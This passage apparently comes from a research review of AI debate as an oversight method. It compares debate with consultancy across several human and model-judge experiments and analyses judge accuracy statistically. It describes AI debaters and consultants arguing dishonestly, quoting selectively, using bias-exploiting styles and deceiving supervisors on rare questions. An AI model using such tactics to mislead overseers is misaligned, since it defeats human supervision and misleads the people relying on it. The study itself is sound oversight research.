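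Khan's judges were underconfident in debates, while Michael's were overconfident near the top of the scale. Two differences could each explain this: Khan's judges had spent an hour or two on a calibration game run by the forecasting site Metaculus, and they could not report more than 95% confidence.

### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive consultants

A debater that is better at winning could be better at explaining the truth or better at hiding it. To find out which, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 versions of four language models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share of debates equal to

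$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

Averaged over several model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, and a version of GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60. Under the rating formula, GPT-4-Turbo would be expected to win about 76% of debates between the two. Each debater argued for both answers to every question, so a high rating reflects general persuasiveness, not luck in which answers the debater was assigned.

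More persuasive debaters were better at defending either answer, but their advantage was larger when they defended the right one. So when two copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. But with consultants, selecting more persuasive arguments helped the dishonest ones more than the honest ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

The models had already been trained to give truthful answers that people like, so the researchers suggest that honest consultants had little left to gain, while dishonest ones could discover new tricks. If consultants always persuade the judge, the judge's accuracy falls to chance, whereas two opposing debaters can't both win. The stories usually contain better evidence for the right answer, and a stronger debater is more likely to find it. But there is no guarantee that persuasiveness will keep helping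 honest debaters more than dishonest ones, and the advantage might shrink on questions where the best evidence is hard to quote or easy to misread.

There is less evidence from human judges, but it points the same way. Khan and colleagues collected 519 verdicts on debates and consultancies by two weaker models, a version of Claude 2.1 and the version of GPT-3.5 mentioned above. Judges were less accurate with these debates than in any of the trials with GPT-4 models, although the questions were different. They were about equally accurate with both weak models, even though the models' ratings were 139 points apart. People and model judges evidently aren't persuaded by quite the same things. In Michael's experiment, replacing GPT-4 with human experts raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was significant.

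These results come from the models of 2023 and 2024, which often argued half-heartedly for wrong answers or conceded outright. That makes judges look more accurate than they would be if both sides argued well. Khan and colleagues worked hard on prompts to prevent concessions. In a later project at New York University, people who couldn't program judged debates about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team dropped the project after two pilots, chiefly because the models couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Current models are much more capable and could be better both at finding the decisive quotation and at explaining it away.

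### What verified quotations do

Khan's software checked quotations by searching the story for the same words in the same order, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Judges saw matching quotations in green and the rest in yellow. The researchers point out that without this check, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and a judge who can't see the real one would have no way to tell.

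The quotation about Si Pond's watch ended just before the words about shares. It would have passed the check, but in a debate the opponent can quote the rest of the sentence.

Marking quotations as verified helps only if judges use the marks, and at first the model judges didn't. When Khan and colleagues changed the labels in finished transcripts so that one side's genuine quotations appeared unverified, the judge's accuracy stayed the same. After they rewrote the judge's instructions, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations lost their verified labels and low when the right side's did. Human judges seem to have needed less instruction, since most of those surveyed said they relied mainly on quotes.

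The researchers then tested how much quotations and arguments each contributed, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. In three versions of the debate, debaters could present only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy. Being able to write arguments apparently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

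This agrees with the single-turn experiment of 2022, in which people who had the story and the extracts did slightly worse when they also read the arguments. The two results have different weaknesses. The human judges of 2022 could read the text around each extract, so they needed explanations less. The model judge couldn't, but model judges have faults, such as favouring longer arguments even when they are worse, that may exaggerate the harm done by explanations. On the same kind of debate, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time and people were right 88%, so people may also be better at ignoring bad explanations.

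Research on a different task suggests that people can have the same difficulty with explanations. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who used an AI assistant to check facts in AI-written text. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. However, the assistant had no opponent to challenge its explanations.

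Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find transcripts with both arguments and quotations more natural to read. They never gave human judges the quotations alone. That test would be fairly easy to run, since a program could delete the arguments from the existing transcripts. If judges still scored 88%, they would not need the arguments to reach a verdict. The arguments might still affect which quotations appear, because debaters choose later quotations in reply to their opponent's claims.

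### How long a verdict takes

At Brysbaert's average of 238 words per minute, a 900-word transcript takes

$$\frac{900}{238} \approx 3.8 \text{ minutes}$$

to read once. Judges took longer than that. Khan and colleagues report more than 1,000 hours of judging and 6,476 verdicts in total, which works out at

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 60}{6{,}476} \approx 9.3 \text{ minutes}$$

per verdict, or somewhat more. This is a rough average over very different sessions. In interactive sessions judges waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round, some early transcripts were much longer than 900 words, and people who saw no transcript probably answered quickly. Judges also had to explain every verdict in writing.

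Nine minutes is almost ten times the median of 57 seconds judges spent in the single-turn experiment, and about half the time an average reader would need for the whole story. A debate therefore saves a judge some time on this task, but less than you might expect from a 900-word transcript.

Pooling the verdicts of six judges takes nearly an hour of their combined time, while one person could read the story in about 20 minutes. Pooling raises accuracy to between 95% and 98%, but this is useful mainly as a sign of what debate could do when nobody can read the source. The gain also seems to depend on having different judges. Human groups became more accurate in both debate and consultancy. When GPT-4-Turbo voted repeatedly on the same transcripts, its accuracy rose by about four points in debate but fell slightly in consultancy, presumably because the same lies misled it each time.

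No experiment has set a strict time limit for judges who see the debate but not the story. Reading a transcript of this length takes nearly four minutes, so a 90-second limit would rule it out. A judge with five minutes could finish reading but would have little time to compare quotations.

### What changed after 2022

The experiments before and after 2022 differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them can explain the results.

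| Feature | 2022 experiments | Hidden-story experiments | Separate test with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | On the judge's screen | Hidden except for quotations | None with published accuracy |
| Time | 90 seconds, or five minutes per judgment | No limit | Only 60 to 120 seconds, with the story on screen |
| Replies | None, or one from a new writer | Three rounds, or as many as the judge wants | One added reply, which made almost no difference |
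| Judge's questions | Not allowed | Allowed in some or all sessions | Yes, with no difference in accuracy |
| Who argues | Freelance writers | Experienced debaters or language models | Partly: weaker models gave lower accuracy, on other questions |
| Choice of questions | Wider pool | Hard questions that every full reader got right | None |
| Compared with | The same story and extracts, without arguments | One consultant, or no help at all | None |

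The judge's questions are the least promising of the explanations that Michael and colleagues offered for their better result, because Khan's judges did just as well without asking any. The number of rounds doesn't seem decisive either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with model judges, and accuracy was highest after one or two. Weaker judges became less accurate as the debates went on.

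There is more evidence for hiding the story, but it comes only from model judges. When Khan and colleagues gave debaters and judge the same information, on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, the judge was usually less accurate with a debate than without one. They suggest that a judge who can work on the question directly may disregard the debate, much as some people did in 2022. But debaters who know no more than the judge also have less to offer, so this experiment didn't isolate the effect of hiding a text.

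The last row of the table may matter most. Judges' accuracy differed less than the headline results suggest. With five minutes and the story on screen, judges in the two-turn experiment were right in 78% to 83% of the verdicts they gave after reading arguments. Judges who couldn't see the story scored 84% and 88%. Michael and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the questions and the judges' access to the story differed, and the two-turn judges could abstain. But the groups that debate was compared with had different kinds of help. In 2022 the comparison group already had the story and extracts chosen by two opponents, and was right at least about 81% of the time. Later comparison groups had one unreliable adviser or nothing, and scored 74%, 78% or 60%.

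These results could all be true if most of the useful information is in the extracts. Arguments would then add little for a judge who already has extracts from both sides. A debate would still work better than a consultancy, because a dishonest consultant leaves out the extracts that matter, and much better than judging without any extracts. This explanation fits the result of the test that used only quotations, but it is still a conjecture for human judges, and it doesn't tell us how much the extra time contributed.

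### Later experiments with human judges

Nobody seems to have repeated the hidden-story experiments with new human judges. Later researchers have reused the design with model judges, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader set of tests, also with language models in place of people. Valentine, who worked on the Khan experiment, agreed with a critic on the AI Alignment Forum that debate needed testing in other domains.

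The closest later comparison of debate and consultancy with human judges is about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of the mainstream scientific view. After three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, the participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. Judges could ask questions, and a session took about 11 minutes.

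Over 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's gain of about seven points accounts for most of the final ten-point gap. The judges' confidence was also more reliable after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. In the later conference version, Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage at 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

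The ten-point gap matches the gaps Michael and Khan found, which makes it less likely that their results were flukes. But the comparison is again with consultancy. The Rahman study also has no group that saw only the sources the debaters cited, so it can't show whether judges need the arguments.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic situation, in which people knew that the AI system was usually right. Their 192 participants answered difficult questions by talking to a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right on its own. Half of the participants first read arguments it had written for both answers. The arguments did not help overall, but they made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time, so a method that helps people catch errors will look better there than with an adviser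 who is mostly right.

Human judges can also favour an argument for bad reasons. In some debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater had an argument designed to exploit a common bias. Of the 196 judges of these debates who explained their verdicts, 121 (62%) sided with that debater. Judges who said they had relied on physical evidence sided with that debater in 31 of 45 cases, so paying attention to evidence didn't protect them.

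## Questions that are hard because they need expert knowledge

A judge who hasn't read a story is missing only that text, which settles the question. With questions about physics, law or medicine, the judge lacks background knowledge that no short extract can supply, and may already believe something false about the subject. Quotations also help less, because software can confirm that a sentence appears in an article but not that the article is right, and some debates have no source to quote.

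*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a kind of check that could replace a verified quotation. In its mathematical model, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system replies. Suppose a system claims that a conference schedule meets all 1,000 of its requirements when it breaks 50 of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 5% chance of finding a broken one, and needs 59 such checks for a 95% chance. Most debates about facts offer no check of this kind. A judge can ask for more detail, but an invented detail may sound as convincing as a real one.

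### Debates about science and technology

Carro and colleagues published five experiments of this kind in October 2026, in which 507 people each made one decision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers wrote 100 questions, ten on each of ten subjects such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and planets around other stars. For each question, the judge chose between a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail.

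One question is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because supersonic travel wasn't viable. The debater for the true statement cited Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. The other debater denied that a working supersonic airliner existed, arguing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can reject this immediately, but other judges have only the debaters' conflicting claims, because the debates had no verified quotations and the instructions forbade looking anything up.

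Both debaters also had to argue from a general claim about the subject. Here the dishonest debater had to argue that humans have never built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up agreeing with each other. The rule probably made the dishonest debater's job harder, since a sweeping falsehood is easier to recognise than a narrow one.

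Each of the two debaters had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge had at most 600 words to read, which takes about two and a half minutes at an average speed. A consultant had the same limit, so judges of consultancies read half as much as judges of debates, unlike in the story experiments. They could, however, ask questions.

The researchers acknowledge that the questions require knowledge but very little reasoning. No subject experts checked the statements, and some are arguable. For example, one supposedly true belief is that 3D printing has made it possible to make human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

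### Why half the judges began with a false belief

Before seeing the specific question, participants chose between two general statements about the subject, for example that humans have developed supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. Roughly half chose the false one. Where the split was uneven, Carro and colleagues removed people at random from the larger group.

The researchers wanted similar numbers of judges to start out right and wrong because a debate can change a judge's mind in either direction. If every judge started out right, the experiment could only show whether debates mislead people. If every judge started out wrong, a debate that confused them into guessing would look helpful. In the main debate group, 47 people held the true belief and 45 held the false one. The consultancy group was less balanced, with 48 and 32.

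The general belief was only a rough guide to the specific answer, matching it 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. Still, the belief made a large difference to accuracy. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20% before the debate to 44% after it among people with the false belief, and from 62% to 70% among people with the true belief. Neither increase was significant on its own. People with the false belief had more room to improve, and they still finished below chance.

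### How much debate changed

The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of people. In the last two groups, participants read a debate and answered alone, then discussed the question with others. The table shows their answers from before the discussion.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
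| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, main group | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 157 | 190 | 58 | 25 |

(With the 89 people in the fifth experiment, these groups add up to 493, which leaves 14 of the 507 decisions unaccounted for.)

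The main debate group improved from 38 right answers out of 92 to 53, or from 41.3% to 57.6%. This improvement is statistically significant, with $p = 0.028$ after a correction for the number of tests. The final accuracy, however, is not significantly different from chance level. Ninety-two people who guessed would get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{92 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 4.8.$$

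Fifty-three is only about one and a half standard deviations higher, and an exact test gives $p \approx 0.17$, so this group alone can't show that the debates did more than confuse people.

The two discussion groups provide more evidence, because they read the same kind of debate and answered before talking to anyone. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or 190 right answers out of 324. Guessing would give 162 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so 190 is more than three standard deviations above chance. Confusion can't explain the gain, because these judges started close to 50%. Debate seems to have helped, but only by about ten points, and judges still gave the wrong answer more than 40% of the time.

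Debate and consultancy, in which people heard from a single adviser, differed mainly in how often people abandoned a right answer. Of the 41 people who were right before a consultancy, 18 (44%) gave up their answer, compared with 25 of 157 (16%) after debates. Mistakes were corrected at similar rates. Of the 39 people who were wrong before a consultancy, 16 (41%) switched to the right answer, compared with 58 of 167 (35%) after debates.

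Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the main debate group.

Other differences between the groups, such as pay, may have affected the results. Participants earned an average of £16.93 an hour in the main debate experiment and £11.48 in consultancy, and the higher pay might have attracted more careful readers or motivated people to read more carefully. The estimated gap in final accuracy between these two groups is also imprecise, at about nine points with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to 24.

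In the fifth experiment, judges read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same subject. For example, learning that Concorde existed might help a judge answer a question about its crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the two questions might have differed in difficulty.

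### Confident judges, votes and discussion

Judges were right more often when they were more confident. Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from the debate and discussion experiments and found that 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy by just one more point and left only 27.6% of the verdicts. A quarter of these most confident verdicts would therefore still reward the wrong debater, a much larger share than in Khan and colleagues' story debates.

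Carro and colleagues formed 72 artificial groups of three judges. A majority vote was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these numbers to 33 and 47. They call weighted voting the most accurate method, at 65.3%, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups.

Voting didn't remove the effect of prior beliefs. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members of a group had started with the true general belief, but only 44% of the time when most had started with the false one.

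Discussing the question didn't help either. Groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who talked with two AI models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Model judges

Most of the AI models that judged the same debates could answer most of the questions correctly beforehand. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 93%. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant, and the model did no better with consultancy. The accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

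The order of the arguments also affected the small models. After a debate, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but not weaker AI models. The improvements support this, but the larger models still finished between 79% and 96% right, far above the human judges, so they had little to gain from the debates. To give them more room to improve, the researchers instructed them to adopt a true or false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% right, although Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. People with false beliefs improved more, but they actually held those beliefs, whereas a model that sticks to its instructed belief may just be following instructions.

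### Claims about COVID-19

People are more likely to have strong opinions about a pandemic they lived through than about exoplanets. Rahman and colleagues chose their 68 judges from 650 people they had surveyed about COVID-19. The sceptics among them believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks.

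The researchers included misinformation among the sources that the AI debaters and consultants could cite, to give each side some support. Judges couldn't open the sources. A citation in these debates was therefore much weaker evidence than a verified quotation from a story.

| Judges' views | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
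| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and only 5 for sceptics, mostly because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics slightly better. The 5-point advantage was not significant, and neither was the difference between the groups ($p = 0.13$), so these results don't show that debate works better on people with mainstream views.

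The sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else. Someone who trusts masks in general can wrongly reject a true claim that cloth masks offer weak protection, and a sceptic can accept it for a poor reason. General beliefs mattered more in the 2026 experiments because Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief.

In the consultancy sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 37% of the time when it defended the wrong one. These figures combine the published subgroups. Judges who started out right gave in about half the time when challenged by a consultant defending the wrong answer.

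As in the 2026 experiments, debate was better at preserving right answers than at correcting wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues grouped judges by their initial confidence. Across these groups, 12% to 20% of judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% to 41% after a consultancy. Among judges who started out wrong, results didn't differ significantly between the two formats at any confidence level.

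The comparison is flawed, though, because part of the ten-point gap may come from the choice of judges. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They weren't noticeably better informed, since accuracy before the debates was only two points higher than before the consultancies, but careful reading would help them during a debate.

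### When the adviser is usually right

People usually consult an AI system because they expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments, with questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and in both experiments the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, spending a median of about seven minutes per question. Participants were right 55% of the time without help and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. The half who first read arguments for both answers scored 73%, and the rest scored 69%.

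To beat a model that is right 75% of the time, a judge has to reject its answers selectively. If the judge rejects a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, then the judge's accuracy is

$$0.75(1-a) + 0.25b,$$

which is above 0.75 only if $b > 3a$. So the judge must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Each participant saw one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 got it right, so $b$ was 37.5%. From the overall accuracy, $a$ must have been about 18%. The participants were roughly twice as likely to reject a wrong answer, which is better than chance but not enough. If the model were right 95% of the time, they would need to be 19 times as likely.

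Even some of those 72 successes are weak evidence of the judges' skill. In 20 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught a contradiction in its replies or combined them to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work well against a system that lies consistently.

People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation that depended on the verbs *klaku* and *krixa*, the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meaning of each.

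People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they could have scored by accepting GPT-4's answers. A separate group of ten people, who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, also scored 73%. Two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. With so few people, these two scores may be luck, but they at least show that a person could answer most of the questions by searching the web.

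Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. An explanation for a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the whole explanation seem more reliable. The lists were also not very good, as experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

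In the conference version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On exam questions about general knowledge, participants who got the answer right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy would improve scores without any skill at catching errors, and it would stop working once the model knew everything the person knew. But the message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions.

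### Which comparison is fair

These results cast doubt on nearly every claim that debate beats consultancy, because a real adviser that is usually right is much harder to beat than a consultant that is wrong half the time.

The COVID-19 results can be used to estimate how much this matters. If a consultant is right a share $q$ of the time, and judges are right 84% of the time with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one, their overall accuracy is

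$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q).$$

When the consultant is right half the time ($q = 0.5$), this gives judges an accuracy of about 60%, well below the 70% they achieved with debate. Consultancy matches debate when $q$ is about 0.70, and gives 72% when $q$ is 0.75. This calculation assumes that judges would treat a more reliable consultant the same way. They might trust it more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. But in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, where the adviser was right 75% of the time, judges were right about 82% of the time when the adviser was right and 37.5% when it was wrong, which is very similar to the rates used here.

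Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a stronger comparison. Unlike the usual consultant, the AI system chooses which answer to defend, and training rewards it for being convincing. If the best argument for the correct answer is more convincing than the best argument for the incorrect one, a system trained this way will choose the correct answer, even if it would otherwise deceive people, because defending it earns a higher reward.

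Letting the system choose its answer has another advantage on questions that require a long calculation. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to start a calculation that may contradict that answer, whereas a system free to choose can do the calculation and then defend the result. Roger estimated a 70% probability that a consultant trained this way would beat debate on QuALITY questions.

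Khan, who led the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, disagreed in a comment on the post. He saw no reason to assume that true arguments are more convincing when a non-expert hears only one side. A consultant could give such a judge a plausible argument that $\sqrt{3}$ is rational or an equally plausible one that it is irrational, and the judge might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them and can use each argument to find fault with the other. If the false argument is more convincing, a deceptive system that chooses its own answer can mislead the judge every time, while a consultant assigned an answer at random can do so only half the time. Roger had already answered part of this objection by arguing that anyone who knew false arguments were at least as convincing as true ones would do better to toss a coin than to ask a consultant.

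Defenders of the 50% consultant use it to represent the worst case, a system that deceives its supervisor on the questions that matter. They don't expect real systems to be wrong half the time. Suppose a system is honest on 99% of questions and deceptive on the other 1%. A method that raised judges' accuracy on that 1% from 37% to 70% would add only a third of a percentage point to their overall accuracy, yet it could prevent the most serious mistakes. An experiment that measured average accuracy with a mostly honest adviser would almost certainly miss this improvement.

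The first confirmation-bias experiment fits this argument, since reading arguments for both answers helped only on the questions that the model got wrong. That result might encourage someone who worries about rare deception, but it would teach little to someone who wants as many right answers as possible today.

In another comment on Roger's post, a researcher who had used the 50% consultant accepted the new comparison but wanted a matching version of debate, in which the model also chooses its answer and an opponent then challenges it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any oversight method than by consulting a modern frontier model that chose its own answer. They had not tested multi-round debate themselves.

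## Why competing arguments are hard to check quickly

If a skilled debater could argue just as convincingly for either answer, the argument gives the judge no reason to prefer the answer it supports. To check an argument, the judge has to find something in it that only the debater with the right answer could have produced. How long that takes depends on where the evidence is, and sometimes it isn't in the debate at all.

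### What a convincing argument is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For a judge choosing between answers A and B,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)},$$

where $E$ is whatever the judge has seen and $P(E \mid A)$ is the chance of seeing it if A is right. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the judge has learned nothing.

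Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge reading quickly finds 90% of arguments for right answers convincing, and 80% of arguments for wrong ones. If an undecided judge reads a convincing argument for A, the probability of A rises only from 50% to 53%, because arguments for wrong answers are convincing almost as often. A convincing argument for B then brings it back to 50%. The judge learns something only when one argument is convincing and the other isn't, which happens in 26% of debates, and in those debates the answer with the convincing argument is right only 69% of the time.

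More generally, let $r$ be the share of right arguments that convince the judge and $w$ the share of wrong ones. If the two impressions are independent and $r$ is at least as large as $w$, the judge's accuracy is

$$r(1-w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[rw + (1-r)(1-w)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r-w).$$

The first term covers debates in which only the right argument is convincing, and the second covers those in which the judge has to guess. If 90% of right arguments and 80% of wrong ones are convincing, accuracy is 55%. Making every right argument convincing would raise accuracy only to 60%, while seeing through enough wrong arguments to lower $w$ to 30% would raise it to 80%. When most arguments on both sides are convincing, exposing the wrong ones can therefore raise accuracy much more than improving the right ones.

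Confirming that a quotation is genuine doesn't help a judge choose between answers if both debaters quote accurately. Reading the lines around it is more useful. Suppose those lines support the debater's claim 90% of the time when the answer is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. A successful check then raises the probability that the answer is right from 50% to 64%. Three independent successes raise it to 85%, but the judge needs time for all three checks.

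### Ratings of the 2022 arguments

Parrish and colleagues gave similar ratings to arguments for right and wrong answers in the two-turn experiment. First arguments averaged 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1.

These ratings measure whether a rater could think of a better argument for the same answer, not how convincing the argument was. A 7 for a wrong answer means the writer argued for it nearly as well as the story allowed. The researchers point out that there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate. Raters could therefore more easily think of an alternative to an argument for a wrong answer, which may explain part of the small gap.

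Still, the ratings suggest that a general impression of quality would help only a little. Two people rated each argument, and their scores differed by an average of 1.5 points for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, several times the 0.3-point gap between the average ratings of right and wrong arguments. If this disagreement followed a normal curve and nothing else varied, one person would rate the right argument higher about 57% of the time, or about 66% for counter-arguments. Real differences in quality from one argument to the next would pull both figures closer to 50%. The raters had also read the whole story, while none of the judges had.

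Judges also respond to features that either side can use, such as the length of an argument and the number of extracts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measured the effect of style in debates between language models about four detective mysteries. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a common bias, such as a preference for technical language, without changing the story's evidence. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half of the 64 rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of the 369 judges read one debate, either rewritten or original.

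The new style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Right and wrong sides used it equally often, so it gave no clue to who the culprit was. None of the four styles had a significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average change of style would probably have a smaller effect. Haste doesn't explain the result, because the software made people spend a minimum time on each speech.

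### Selective quotation

The stories in the experiment by Michael and colleagues averaged 27,700 characters, enough for about 110 extracts of 250 characters. Suppose that 10% of these seem to support the right answer and 3% seem to support the distractor by chance. The honest debater then has 11 useful extracts and the dishonest debater has about 3. In the single-turn experiment, each debater could attach at most 3 extracts, so the judge would see 3 on each side and not know that one debater had 8 more.

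A debate opponent helps by quoting what the other side leaves out, but in a consultancy, which has no opponent, the judge has to ask for it. Among consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, Michael and colleagues attributed 52%, and Khan and colleagues 74%, to the judge's failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Asking for contrary evidence often doesn't help, because an honest consultant who has none and a dishonest one who is hiding it will both offer nothing.

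True statements can also mislead in combination. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), which covers debates between people. Their rules made each debater attack one specific claim, so if every claim was true and only the overall impression was false, the honest debater had nothing to attack. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules so that debaters could also argue about which answer the claims supported. Debaters on story questions could always do this, but the judge must then follow an argument about relevance instead of looking up a fact.

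### Claims about what the story never says

Ruling out bounty hunters in the story of the alien ship would take the whole text, and reading a small part of it barely helps. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the story contains a sentence that would settle such a question, and that it could be anywhere. If the judge reads a share $f$ of the story without finding it, the chance that it exists falls to

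$$\frac{1-f}{2-f}.$$

A judge can read about 8% of the story in 90 seconds, and should then still put the chance at 48%. After reading half the story, the judge should put it at 33%.

A debater whose argument depends on a sentence in the story can save the judge from searching for it. Suppose the sentence has a 50% chance of existing, and the debater would find and quote it 90% of the time if it did. If the debater doesn't quote it, the chance that it exists falls to 9%. To learn as much alone, the judge would have to read 90% of the story without finding it. If the debater would find it only half the time, the chance falls only to 33%.

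A judge who believes a claim because nobody rebutted it is misled when the dishonest debater falsely says the text doesn't mention something and the honest debater overlooks the sentence that does.

### Evidence spread over many weak hints

Some answers rest on many details that prove little on their own. In a comment on Bowman's post about the single-turn experiment, Barnes gave the example of ten quotations that each weakly support the same answer.

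Suppose there are ten independent quotations for the right answer, each 1.3 times as likely to appear in the story if that answer is right as if it is wrong. Together they have a likelihood ratio of $1.3^{10} \approx 13.8$, which would take an undecided judge to 93% confidence in the right answer. A judge who sees only three of them, with a combined ratio of 2.2, reaches 69%. If the opponent then produces one striking quotation with a ratio of 3 in favour of the distractor, that judge falls to 42% and chooses the wrong answer. With all ten quotations, the judge would still have been at 82%.

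The judge also has to know whether the quotations are independent. Ten signs of a character's bad temper may all come from one bad morning, in which case they should count for little more than one sign, and the judge should stop at about 57%. Barnes pointed out that the honest debater needs a decent estimate of how much each quotation should count and has to argue that they add up. A judge who hasn't read the story can't easily check either claim.

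### Readings that a debater cannot justify in words

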